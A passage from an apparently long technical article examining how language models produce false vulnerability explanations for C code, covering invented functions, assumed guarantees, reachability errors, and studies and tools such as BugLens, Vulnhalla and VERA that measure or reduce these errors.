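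Liu and colleagues also tested how far a vulnerability claim depends on contracts. They told GPT-5.4 to write any surrounding code, however unreasonable, that compiled and made the claimed flaw appear. It succeeded for 10 of the 12 false reports to curl, in one case by substituting its own `strlen` and in another its own `strcpy`. Most vulnerability claims can be made true if callees may do anything. The four claims that it also confirmed under ordinary instructions each broke a rule that the prompt had left out. These rules concerned the state of curl's cookies, the buffer space a caller must provide, the sign of a time value, and the code running in a single thread. A reporter would have needed to know them to see that the claims were false, but they were not stated in the function itself.

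### Functions that do not exist

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines library hallucinations as errors about the outside facts that code depends on, such as nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters, or wrong data types. In generated code, many of these errors surface on their own because the program doesn't compile or stops when it reaches the missing name. An invented function in a prose explanation of a vulnerability causes no such failure, so somebody has to look the function up to catch the mistake.

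In May 2025, curl received a polished example through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two data streams depend on each other. It included scripts, a severity rating and output from the debugger GDB showing a crash in `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. ngtcp2 is a real library, and the function name follows its style.

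*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg said that the function did not exist in curl and that the GDB session was fake. The report itself presents the crash under the heading "Expected Output". The protocol feature was also wrong, because the HTTP/3 standard dropped the HTTP/2 scheme that lets streams depend on one another. The report seems to combine a real HTTP/2 feature with the name of HTTP/3 and a plausible function to connect them.

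Reports like this provide little evidence of how experts use models. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that many of the reporters seemed to believe sincerely that they were helping, and that a reporter with a poor record could simply open a new account. A skilled researcher would probably have searched for the function before sending anything. Stenberg's own reaction to the report is more relevant. He told his audience that it looked legitimate and that he spent far too much time on it, which he attributed to his inexperience with such reports at the time.

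It is unclear how common invented functions were. Liu and colleagues reviewed 49 entries on curl's public list of AI slop and found that only 12 named both a bug and a usable location in the code. Some of the others pointed to places that don't exist, but the rest failed for different reasons, such as complaining about missing documentation. The list is also a collection of bad reports, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for models.

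The problem has since shrunk a great deal. According to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of curl reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16% by April 2026, although almost every reporter now used AI. In a later post on the same blog, Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The remaining errors are likely to involve real functions. *Phantom Findings* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Drata, describes a similar shift in bug bounties, from invented endpoints to attacks that fail at one step because the real software sanitises the input further along.

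### Citations that do not support the claim

A claim about a contract is more persuasive when it cites a source. Claude Sonnet 5's "accepted kernel convention" and the Gemini agent's "common C++ programming patterns" sound like sources, but neither names anything a reader could look up. A convention also describes only what most functions do, while a vulnerability claim depends on what one particular function does, and attackers can exploit a function that departs from the convention.

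Drata warns that a model cannot confirm that a CVE it cites applies to the software in question. The citation can still look solid because the entry exists and anyone can read it. Suppose a model defended the HTTP/3 report by citing CVE-2026-10536. The entry is real and concerns curl, stream dependencies and corrupted memory. But it describes HTTP/2, and the flaw depends on the order of an application's own calls, so it does not support a claim about a malicious HTTP/3 server. A researcher has to check the component, the affected versions and the conditions, as well as whether the entry exists.

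The same problem occurs with manuals, on a smaller scale. A model may quote the right page but for the wrong system, as with the two versions of `snprintf`, or for the wrong release. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists inconsistent library versions among the causes of hallucinated code.

### How often models invent guarantees

There seems to be no solid estimate of how often models attribute false guarantees to functions in C libraries or operating systems. Most research on library hallucinations studies models that write code, often in languages other than C. For example, *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria and Pârțachi, 2026) examined models that move Android programs from an old programming interface to a new one. The models often recognised the right replacement but surrounded it with imports, constructors and constants that don't exist. The paper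 found that standard metrics can't reliably detect these inventions.

Within security, *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* found that models invented facts about libraries, but those models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the systems that professionals use.

Stenberg, by contrast, counts knowledge of third-party libraries among the strengths of AI analysers, both in the post about Mythos on daniel.haxx.se and in the talk that Brockmeier covers. The tools can flag when curl makes a bad assumption about the data another library returns, which he says a normal code analyser can't do because it analyses only curl's own code. The best current models can probably describe the contracts of popular libraries more accurately than most of the people asking. They have less information about a project's internal functions, whose contracts may never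 have been written down.

### What the source and the manual settle

Checking names against a reference list removes invented ones almost completely. Tileria and Pârțachi extract every symbol from the generated code and look it up in a list built from the interface's documentation. A researcher can check the names in an explanation with a text search, but the search has to cover the right project and version. Searching curl's own files for a function that starts with `ngtcp2` would prove little, because a real one would be in the ngtcp2 library.

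Giving a model the called function's source also corrects many false guarantees. When *VULPO* added the code of `devm_kasprintf` and of the helper it calls, the models recognised the missing null check. The helper's code was necessary because `devm_kasprintf` passes the allocation on to it, and the possible null return appears only there. Someone who pastes in only the called function may still get the wrong answer.

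An agent with access to every file may also fail to open the relevant one. In another test by Sistla and colleagues, two snippets differed only in that one called a method named `value`. The agent never retrieved that method and wrongly concluded that the snippets behaved differently. Even if it retrieves the code, it can still interpret the definition based on its name, as it did with `IsEmpty`.

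*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a more general reason for such failures. A model treats an obligation, such as showing that a pointer can't be null, as met once it can produce a fluent reason. But explaining why a pointer is probably not null doesn't establish that it isn't. The paper's system extracts possible protections from the code itself, and the model decides only which of them are real. The model therefore can't invent a check or decide whether the code is safe, though it may still misjudge a check that exists.

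Source code also shows what a function does, which is not always what it guarantees. If a lookup function never returns null in the current release, a caller that doesn't check for null has no vulnerability today. But the maintainers may be free to return null in the next release, which would break the caller. The current behaviour is enough to judge a claim about software in use now, but reviewing whether the calling code is sound requires knowing the contract, which the source may not reveal. In the libgit2 case, a reader of both functions can see that the program will crash, but can't tell whether a null pointer on success was a deliberate signal that the caller should have handled.

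Finally, a guarantee can be real but irrelevant to the flaw. The Mythos report on curl, which Stenberg quotes on daniel.haxx.se, linked its finding of zero memory-safety vulnerabilities to curl's protective helper functions. These cap buffer sizes, set a maximum for every number the program parses and guard a copying function against overflow. The report concluded that these defences systematically close off the classes of bug that would normally turn up in so large a codebase. But the double-free and use-after-free flaws that emerged in the following months concerned which code releases memory and when, which these limits on size cannot prevent.

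## False arguments about whether an attacker can reach a bug

To determine whether an attacker can reach a bug, a researcher has to read everything that calls the affected code, back to the places where outside data enters the program. Reading the functions that the code calls serves a different purpose, which is to learn what those functions guarantee. A model can argue confidently about the callers without having received any of them.

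### Calls, conditions and control

The word "reachable" covers three separate questions.

1. Calls: does a chain of function calls lead from a point where outside data enters the program to the flawed operation?
2. Conditions: can every test along that chain come out the required way in the same run?
3. Control: can the attacker choose the values that make the operation go wrong?

The chain of calls is the easiest part of the argument to prove, because each call is a line of source that a model can quote and a researcher can find with a text search. No single line shows whether the conditions are compatible or who controls the values. An explanation can therefore prove every call and then assert the rest in a closing sentence such as "a remote attacker can trigger this overflow", which looks better supported than it is because it follows the evidence for the calls.

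*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for static-analysis warnings. Such a warning lists the functions that execution passes through, the places where an untrusted value travels, and the state in which the operation fails. The paper treats the functions and places as the tool's report, and works out separately whether any run reaches the failing state.

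Models can get the chain of calls wrong. The source code of the text editor Vim contains two functions named `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no build includes both. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* describes a model that matched one of two consecutive calls to this name to the Haiku version and the other to the Windows version, a sequence that no copy of Vim can run. Models also get conditions backwards. Hu and colleagues describe an explanation in which an error branch runs when a pointer is not null, although in the source it runs only when the pointer is null.

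### One copy routine, two callers

In this program, a device stores a label of up to 32 bytes.

```c
struct device {
    char label[32];
    int  running;
};

void copy_label(struct device *d, const char *src, size_t n)
{
    memcpy(d->label, src, n);
}

void apply_config(struct device *d, const struct config *c)
{
    copy_label(d, c->label, c->label_len);
}

int handle_request(struct device *d, const struct config *c)
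{
    if (c->label_len > sizeof(d->label))
        return -1;
    apply_config(d, c);
    return 0;
}
```

Suppose that `handle_request` receives configurations from the network and that nothing else calls `apply_config`. A model that sees only `copy_label` may report an overflow because the function never compares `n` with 32. The function does lack that comparison, but the report is a false alarm because `handle_request` rejects a 40-byte label two calls earlier. Adding `apply_config` to the prompt wouldn't help, because the check is in `handle_request`.

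Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made this kind of mistake in a Linux kernel test described in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. It reported that the function `create_cache` could return early without releasing memory it had just reserved. But when `create_cache` fails, its caller, `zs_create_pool`, jumps to an error path that releases that memory several calls later.

Now suppose the program has a second way in.

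```c
int restore_backup(struct device *d, FILE *f)
{
    struct config c;
    if (read_config(f, &c) < 0)
        return -1;
    apply_config(d, &c);
    return 0;
}
```

A researcher who remembers the check in `handle_request` might tell the model that callers validate the length and ask whether `copy_label` is safe. A model that accepts this premise will answer yes. The premise is true of `handle_request`, but `restore_backup` also reaches `copy_label` and checks nothing. If `read_config` doesn't limit the length either, a 40-byte label in a backup file writes eight bytes past the end of the array.

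The chain of calls alone doesn't prove that an attacker can trigger the overflow. Suppose `apply_config` did nothing unless `running` was 1, and `restore_backup` returned early unless `running` was 0. The source would still contain the calls, but no run could reach the copy through them unless another thread changed `running` between the two checks.

Whether an attacker controls the label length depends on where the backup file comes from, which the four functions above don't show. If the program writes the file itself, from configurations that `handle_request` has already accepted, no label in it exceeds 32 bytes, and an attacker would need some way to alter the file. If any user can upload a backup, the attacker chooses the length. If only an administrator can, the person who can trigger the overflow already controls the device, and many projects would call it a bug but not a vulnerability.

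### What caused 5,896 false alarms

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* measured how often tools make mistakes when analysing a whole project. It compared five specialised detectors built on language models, two general coding agents (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) and four traditional analysers that work without language models. One of the four was CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code with written queries.

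The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. Claude Code found 192 of them, Codex 165 and CodeQL 37. Of the 25 use-after-free flaws, Codex found ten and Claude Code nine, while the other tools found none.

One of Claude Code's misses came from a false argument about which code runs. A function in the image program ImageMagick reserves a buffer and, on one path, returns early without releasing it. Claude Code judged that path safe because of a release further down the function, which the path never reaches. More often, the agents failed to recognise a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, or never examined the places that call them. The researchers attributed 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to these two causes. Giving the agents a list of the relevant functions raised Codex's score on memory leaks from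 34 to 45 out of 50, and Claude Code's from 40 to 48.

In the second test, the researchers ran the tools on 24 current open-source projects and modules and sampled 6,442 warnings, of which 5,896 were false alarms. They assigned each false alarm a main cause. Across all tools, 3,734 came from a misclassified program point, 861 from missing context across functions and 543 from an overlooked program point. The results differ a good deal between the two groups of tools.

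| Main cause of the false alarm | Language-model tools | Traditional analysers |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified program point | 3,008 (75.0%) | 726 (38.5%) |
| Missing context across functions | 330 (8.2%) | 531 (28.1%) |
| Overlooked check, release or other key point | 362 (9.0%) | 181 (9.6%) |
| Path that the program's structure rules out | 188 (4.7%) | 213 (11.3%) |
| Path that branch conditions or values rule out | 50 (1.2%) | 197 (10.4%) |
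| Other | 70 (1.7%) | 40 (2.1%) |
| Total | 4,008 | 1,888 |

A misclassified program point is a harmless operation that a tool treats as dangerous. For example, a model mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory in C++ and warned that the variable might be null. Another tool marked Java's `Map.put()`, which stores an entry in a table, as a place where injected data does damage.

The table misleadingly makes reachability look like a minor problem for language-model tools. When a warning had several faults, the researchers looked first for a misclassified point and recorded that as the cause, so a warning that also ignored the callers isn't counted under missing context. Also, one configuration, the detector IRIS running on the old model GPT-4, produced 1,870 of the 4,008 false alarms and 1,640 of the 3,008 misclassified points.

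Claude Code is closer to what researchers use today. Of its 103 false alarms, 43 came from misclassified points. Another 57, more than half, were errors about how the rest of the program affects the suspicious line. These came from missing context, an overlooked check or release, or a path that the program can't take.

Nine of Codex's 44 warnings were false alarms, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex used its tools, for example to search or open files, about 32 times per warning, and Claude Code about 21 times. The researchers think this helps explain the difference in false alarms. The models also differ, and the comparison is rough because there were so few warnings.

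Most of these labels are machine-assisted. Two of the researchers first inspected 355 warnings by hand and drew up the list of causes. Codex then labelled the sampled warnings true or false and sorted the false ones by cause. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 94.36% of its true-or-false labels and 87.76% of its causes. Codex also labelled its own warnings, but it raised so few per project that the hand-checked sample should have included all of them. The smaller differences in the table could be due to mislabelling.

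### Checks that are present but do not work

A model that does find a check may call the code safe because of it, without working out whether the check is effective. Li and Pei (2025) observed this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, when they gave six models warnings about Linux drivers. This function is adapted from one of their examples.

```c
int limit_count(int count, int strict)
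{
    if (count > MAX_ITEMS && strict)
        return MAX_ITEMS;
    return count;
}
```

If `strict` is 0, the function returns `count` unchanged, however large it is, even though the function's name and the comparison suggest that the result never exceeds `MAX_ITEMS`. Checks usually do accompany safe code, so a model that relies on this association will be right most of the time, but it will be wrong about code that has a check and is still unsafe.

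Li and Pei tested whether models could tell bugs from false alarms in 120 warnings from Linux sound drivers, 22 of which were real. When asked only whether each warning was real, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 each missed 18 of the 22 bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed only one, but it also accepted 51 of the 98 false alarms. Li and Pei then had the models work through the code in stages and collect the checks they found, without detailed guidance on how to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only two false alarms this time but missed 17 bugs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from six misses to 14. Li and Pei attribute this to overconfidence, saying that models default to "not a bug" when they find signs of validation. o3-mini and o1 improved under the same procedure but still missed ten and eight bugs. Asking a model whether anything checks a length may therefore make it more likely to wrongly dismiss a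 bug.

In the sound drivers, for example, a user's request identifies a sound control either by a number or by a name and an index. The kernel function `snd_ctl_find_id` checks that the index falls within the control's range only when it searches by name. If the request contains a non-zero number, the function looks the control up by that number and returns before comparing the index. A successful search therefore doesn't prove that the index is in range, though it's natural to conclude that it does. The user fills in both fields, so an attacker controls the index and also decides whether the check runs. Li and Pei name this bypass as the main reason for the models' misses in such cases.

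Human reviewers make the same mistake. In the original study of these drivers, the team that built the analysis tool Suture dismissed four of the 24 real bugs as false alarms. One of the four involved a check that looks effective but that an attacker can bypass.

The models in that experiment are old, but Li and colleagues found the same weakness with GPT-5.5. They used 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs. Several methods that leave the decision to the model missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs (27.5% to 45.0%). One of the drivers rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value as the limit of a loop that fills a 16-entry array. The check fails for some negative values, although it is beside the loop and looks sufficient. A structure defined elsewhere in the kernel makes the value a signed 64-bit number, and the driver copies it into a 32-bit `int`. The value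 −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes one entry past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

### Assuming the worst, then fetching the callers

Li and Pei's remedy, a system called BugLens, starts by ignoring every check. The model must assume that the attacker can set the suspicious value to anything its type allows, then describe the damage that would follow. At this stage, BugLens discards a warning only if no such value would do harm. With o3-mini, this removed 60 of the 98 false alarms and none of the real bugs. Without the assumption, o3-mini wrongly discarded five real bugs at the same stage.

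For the remaining warnings, the model works out what the program needs in order to reach the dangerous operation, traces the value back towards its source and collects the checks on the way. It then splits each check into cases, each with the condition under which it applies and the range it leaves for the value. `limit_count` has two cases:

- If `strict` is not zero, the result is at most `MAX_ITEMS`.
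- If `strict` is zero, the result can be any `int`.

The model may rule out the bug only if a check makes the value safe on every path to the operation. If the attacker controls whether that check runs, the model must treat it as skipped.

BugLens also teaches the model to distinguish rejecting a value from overwriting it. Suppose a program sets `u = v + 1` and returns an error if `u` is negative. If the program continues past this check, `v` must be at least −1. If the program instead sets a negative `u` to zero and continues, `u` is safe, but `v` could still have any value, and later code may use it.

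With this guidance, o3-mini missed none of the 22 bugs and accepted only three false alarms. The guidance helped some models less, with Gemini 2.5 Pro still missing 12 bugs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13. The o3-mini result also depends on a majority vote over repeated answers, since single runs missed bugs. Li and Pei wrote the guidance after studying such misses, seemingly on some of the same warnings, so it would probably work less well on new code.

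The model in BugLens can request function definitions, data structures and callers as it works. *Vulnhalla* (Kosman, 2025), from the security company CyberArk, describes a similar method for CodeQL alerts. The model first receives the whole function that contains the alert, then requests whatever else it needs. CodeQL took about two and a half minutes to answer each request, so Kosman had it list every function, caller, structure and macro in advance. Looking one up in this list takes about three seconds.

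Kosman found that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, could misjudge a CodeQL alert even when given the entire program. The short test program reads at most 16 characters, adds a terminator and copies the result, at most 17 bytes, into a 17-byte buffer. CodeQL flags the copy because its length comes from the source. ChatGPT requested more context when given only that line, but wrongly confirmed the alert when given the whole program. It answered correctly once the prompt required it to first list where each buffer was declared, how large it was and what constrained it. Kosman thinks the original prompt led the model to confirm that the pattern existed instead of checking whether the copy could overflow.

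Across 100 large C projects, Vulnhalla reduced 2,652 alerts to 442. Kosman calls 144 of those real, but means only that they were not false positives. The function might never be called, or might run only in tests. Seven of the findings received CVE numbers. Kosman describes the drop in alerts as a reduction in false positives, but the post gives no count of real flaws among the 2,210 discarded alerts. The models in the other experiments dismissed many real bugs, so Vulnhalla may well have discarded some too.

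In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, an analyser called Frama-C/Eva decides whether an error can occur, rather than the model. The model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the necessary state and calls the code in question, and the analyser works out every value the variables could take. The model can still build a false assumption into the harness. For the sound driver with the 16-entry array, it might restrict the input to between 0 and 16, as in normal use, and the analyser would correctly find no error because the harness leaves out the attack. EVIDENT therefore lets the input take any value its type allows, and checks that the harness still passes through the places named in the warning.

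With four models, EVIDENT cleared 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and dismissed none of the 40 bugs. This is the best result here, but zero misses in 40 bugs is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%. Li and colleagues also acknowledge their checks don't prove that the harness preserves every route to the error.

### Why reachability costs the most to check

Checking whether an attacker can reach a bug can mean repeating the whole analysis. By contrast, a reader can check an explanation of what a line does by trying a few values, and can usually check a claim about a called function by reading that function and its manual page.

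A claim that no attacker can reach a bug is harder to check than a claim that one can, because it covers every route to the bug instead of one. If a function has three callers, each of those has three, and each of those has three, there are 27 call chains to check. An explanation can list the callers that the model read, but it can't show that the list is complete, and finding that out takes the same search that the model was supposed to save the researcher. A second model asked to challenge the explanation has the same problem unless it searches for callers itself.

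Text search doesn't find every caller either. The kernel uses a stored pointer to call the driver function with the faulty 16-entry check, and the line that does this, `kctl->put(kctl, control)`, doesn't contain the function's name. Build settings determine which of several functions with the same name is compiled. A correct answer can also become wrong, because a later release may add a caller like `restore_backup` without changing `copy_label`.

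*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports spending more than 150 person-hours inspecting 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes each. That includes working out why each false alarm was false, so a verdict alone would take less time. Kosman assumed three minutes per alert in the Black Hat Europe talk *Flaw And Order*. The 90,288 CodeQL alerts for curl, Redis, Linux and FFmpeg would take one person about 2.1 years at that rate, and more than 17 years at 25 minutes each.

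Under this kind of time pressure, an expert is likely to check the line that overflows but trust the sentence about callers. The expert can save time by asking the model for the callers' names and line numbers instead of a statement that callers validate the length. For `copy_label`, that means one direct caller, `apply_config`, and two functions above it. A search for `apply_config` takes seconds and would show whether the model left out `restore_backup`.

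## Correct verdicts with false explanations

A model can misread a line of C, assume a guarantee that doesn't exist or overlook a caller and still be right that the code is vulnerable. These errors matter even when the flaw is real, because the people who fix it, rate its severity and search for similar flaws work from the explanation.

### The stale comment

This function removes an entry from a cache. It is adapted from an example that Hu and colleagues seem to have written to illustrate the problem.

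```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key)
{
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e)
        return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);       /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
    }
}
```

The comment beside `cache_remove` is out of date. The function removes the key from the cache's index but doesn't free the entry. The real flaw is in the last call. `refs` counts the parts of the program still using the entry. When it reaches zero, `evict_entry` frees the name and the entry, then reads `e->name` for the log.

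The model correctly answered that this code contains a use-after-free, but it wrongly explained that `cache_remove` frees the entry, so that the next line, which lowers `e->refs`, uses freed memory. It had followed the comment and overlooked both real calls to `free`. Hu and colleagues had a second model check the explanation, and the same comment misled that model too.

### What a false explanation leads to

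A developer who believes this explanation will probably lower `refs` before calling `cache_remove`, but the log call would still read freed memory. Another might reason that if `cache_remove` frees the entry, the later `free(e)` is a double free, and delete that call. Every evicted entry would then leak, and the log call would still print a freed name.

The explanation also misleads anyone who tries to reproduce the flaw. It implies that every eviction uses freed memory, but the flaw occurs only when an eviction drops the last reference. Someone who tests an entry with two references will see no error and may dismiss the vulnerability as a false alarm.

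The severity rating would also be wrong. Lowering `refs` in freed memory is a write, which can corrupt whatever now occupies that memory. The real flaw is a read whose result goes into a log, and it is usually less serious.

After confirming a flaw, researchers often search the rest of the code for similar ones. Here they would look for code that uses an entry after calling `cache_remove`, and every match based on that pattern alone would be a false alarm. They would have no reason to look for log calls that follow a `free`.

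*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real software in which a call to `strncpy` read out of bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the flaw in place.

Automated patching tools can easily produce a fix that misses the cause of a flaw, even when they start with an input that triggers it. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one such system, calls a patch plausible if the program compiles, the input no longer triggers the flaw and the existing tests pass. A plausible patch may only suppress the symptom, for instance by removing an important function.

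*ContraFix* (2026) reports 77 patches that passed a benchmark's checks but that people found incorrect on inspection. Of these, 44 were incomplete and 33 broke legitimate behaviour. One incomplete patch, for the media program GPAC, addressed a late symptom, whereas the developers had corrected an earlier rule for undoing a failed command. The patch blocked the path the test input took but left other functions that update the same data unprotected.

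Tests may not reveal whether a patch addresses the cause. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), human experts preferred patches from Kumushi, a tool that looks for the root cause, to those from OpenAI's Codex by a margin of 20%, but automated checks showed no such gap. These studies examined patches, not explanations, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a person follows a false explanation.

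### An audit of 64 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested four models on all 64 use-after-free pairs in SVEN, a data set of functions before and after a security fix. The models classified each function in isolation and explained their reasoning in prose. Two security experts then checked whether each answer's verdict and flaw type were correct, whether any outside facts were accurate, and whether the reasoning was based on the code supplied.

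| Model | Correct verdicts | Patched functions called vulnerable | Both versions called vulnerable | Flaw type found | Unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | 13% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | 3% | 22% |

Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% correct verdicts. Based on the first two columns, GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions. It found the right flaw type for only 16% of them, so fewer than a quarter of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts named the actual flaw. That share was about 23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% for Sonnet 5 and 5% for Gemma.

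The unverifiable claims concerned what called functions do or what a project's conventions are. For example, Sonnet 5 claimed an "accepted kernel convention" that the function `disk_seqf_stop` always receives a valid argument. *CVE-2016-7910 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that this was false, because the kernel could run the stop operation even after the matching start operation had failed, causing a use-after-free in `disk_seqf_stop`. Sonnet 5's verdict of "safe" would be right for the patched version and wrong for the vulnerable one, but its explanation would be false for both.

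Some of these functions may be impossible to judge in isolation. A copy of SVEN on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets, includes a pair from the kernel's sound code that differs only in the order of two lines. This is the vulnerable version:

```c
snd_pcm_stream_unlock_irqrestore(substream, flags);
kill_fasync(&runtime->fasync, SIGIO, POLL_IN);
```

The fix calls `kill_fasync` before releasing the lock. The order matters only if other code can free `runtime` once the lock is released, which can't be determined from this function alone. The audit is therefore a fair test of pasting one function into a chat, but probably too harsh for an agent that can open the other files.

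Some of the paper's headline numbers are also higher than its table supports. According to the text, models called both versions vulnerable in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. The text also puts the share of claims citing outside knowledge that were factually wrong at 55–61%, but the table gives only one error rate, 61% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in 44% of its answers, GPT-5.5 in 2%, and the other two models in none.

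According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Sonnet 5 could reach that figure if its false citations and unverifiable claims never appeared in the same answer. The other models could not exceed 28%. These percentages cover all answers, while the abstract's figure covers only correct verdicts, but 60% still looks too high as a general estimate.

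### Two flaws in one function

One of the audit's examples shows how hard it is to judge whether an explanation is right. Sonnet 5 called both versions of the kernel function `kvm_ioctl_create_device` vulnerable and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count the citation as false because, they write, that entry describes a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free.

NVD's *CVE-2019-6974 Detail* attributes the flaw to a race condition that upsets the reference counting and leads to a use-after-free. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-6974* also calls it a use-after-free. A model that named the race and an auditor who expected "use-after-free" could both be describing this flaw correctly, so the low scores for finding the flaw type may partly reflect sound explanations that were marked wrong.

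The citation could still be wrong because the same function had an earlier use-after-free, CVE-2016-10150. Openwall's *Re: CVE request Kernel* (2017), the mailing-list message that assigned the number, explains that the kernel destroyed a device before removing it from a list, and so used it after freeing it. If the audited pair comes from that fix, Sonnet 5 named the wrong flaw. But the 2019 flaw affected kernels before 4.20.8, so the function patched for the first flaw may still have contained the second, in which case calling the "patched" version vulnerable would have been correct.

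Confusing the two flaws would affect the severity rating. *CVE-2016-10150* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the earlier flaw 9.8 out of 10 (critical). *CVE-2019-6974* (2019), from the open vulnerability database OSV, rates the later one 8.1 (high). The later score is based on a difficult attack, as one would expect of a race. If the attack were rated easy and the other settings stayed the same, the score would be 9.8.

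The affected versions differ too. INCIBE lists the earlier flaw for versions 4.8.0 up to 4.8.13. If an administrator running 4.19.0 received a report of the later flaw under the earlier flaw's number, they would wrongly conclude that the machine was safe.

### A larger count, with more context

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities, each in a vulnerable and a patched version, with two prompts. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they supplied the surrounding callers, called functions and type definitions. They used GPT-5 to compare each explanation with a root cause that human experts had verified. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had explanations that didn't match the verified root cause.

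The share was 34.6% when the prompt contained only code and 26.1% when it also named the type of weakness to look for. Missing code therefore can't be the only reason for false explanations. The most frequent errors included ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check, and misreading the logic inside a single function. Invented variables and function calls were less common.

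The 30.3% figure is approximate. Experts disagreed with 9% of the mismatches they checked and 1.5% of the matches, and correcting for this would lower the figure to about 29%. Lu and colleagues also counted generic or incomplete explanations as mismatches, so not all the mismatched explanations were false. Only 2,280 answers were about vulnerable functions, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some "safe" verdicts on patched functions. The mismatch rate among correct "vulnerable" verdicts could well be higher. The models, which included Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the best available.

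### How much trust a correct verdict earns

Researchers often try out a tool on a flaw they already know. In the audit, Sonnet 5 flagged about 64% of the vulnerable functions and 46% of the patched ones, so a "vulnerable" verdict was only about 1.4 times as likely for a vulnerable function as for a patched one. Such a verdict would raise a 50% estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 58%.

The evidence was even weaker for leaked resources, such as files that a program never closes. In a later test with six models, Hu and colleagues found that the models flagged 75% of the functions with a leak and 73% of the safe ones. The models tended to report a leak when a function didn't release a resource itself, although the release might happen elsewhere. A researcher who tried such a model on three known leaks would have a good chance of seeing three correct verdicts, but would learn almost nothing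 about whether it can recognise a leak.

A better trial includes the fixed version of the same function. If the model gives the same explanation for both versions, it has probably not found the flaw. Agreement between models doesn't remove the problem, because all six models called 103 safe functions vulnerable among the 1,468 functions they all judged.

### VERA's structured record

Hu and colleagues built a tool called VERA to check explanations automatically. The model has to fill in a record with four parts instead of writing prose:

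- Scope: the relevant pointers, their starting states and the operations on them.
- Trace: each change of state, such as from allocated to freed, and the path on which it occurs.
- Properties: a judgement for each type of flaw.
- Conclusion: the verdict and the rule that the code breaks.

For `evict_entry`, the record lists `cache_remove` as the operation that frees `e`. VERA parses the source and finds two calls to `free` and a later read that the record omits. It also finds no `free` to support the claimed change from allocated to freed. The false belief was hidden in a fluent sentence, but the record makes it an entry that a program can compare with the code.

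VERA looks for eight types of failure with one check each. Programs with fixed rules carry out five of the checks, language models carry out two, and the check for inconsistent verdicts uses both. Hu and colleagues tested the checks by adding known errors to records produced by Sonnet 5 and counting how many VERA caught. The ranges below cover five types of flaw and, where a model does the checking, three models.

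| Failure | Example | Checked by | Injected errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | The record omits a call to `free` | Program | 53–68% |
| Outside assumption | A function frees memory because a comment suggests it | Model | 20–100% |
| Wrong state change | Memory becomes "freed" where nothing frees it | Program | 100% |
| Alias error | One pointer is marked as freed but its copy is not | Model | 17–100% |
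| Incomplete trace | The trace skips a known operation | Program | 59–71% |
| Invented path | A step refers to a path that the record never declares | Program | 100% |
| Dead code | A step relies on code inside `if (0)` | Program | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | The record finds a violation but concludes "safe" | Both | 100% |

The perfect scores are partly a result of how the test works. Comparing a step's path label with a list of declared labels is simple, and so is noticing a reversed verdict. The path check, as Hu and colleagues describe it, doesn't compare branch conditions with the source, so a record that declares an error branch with its condition backwards would pass. Hu and colleagues argue that the injected errors are realistic, because the flaws that three models listed in 3,000 unaltered records fell into the same eight types.

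The check for outside assumptions, which targets the mistake in the cache example, caught 20–55% of injected errors with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3. With Mistral Large, it caught 90–100% and raised few false alarms. The text mentions only the range 20–47% and calls the check unreliable.

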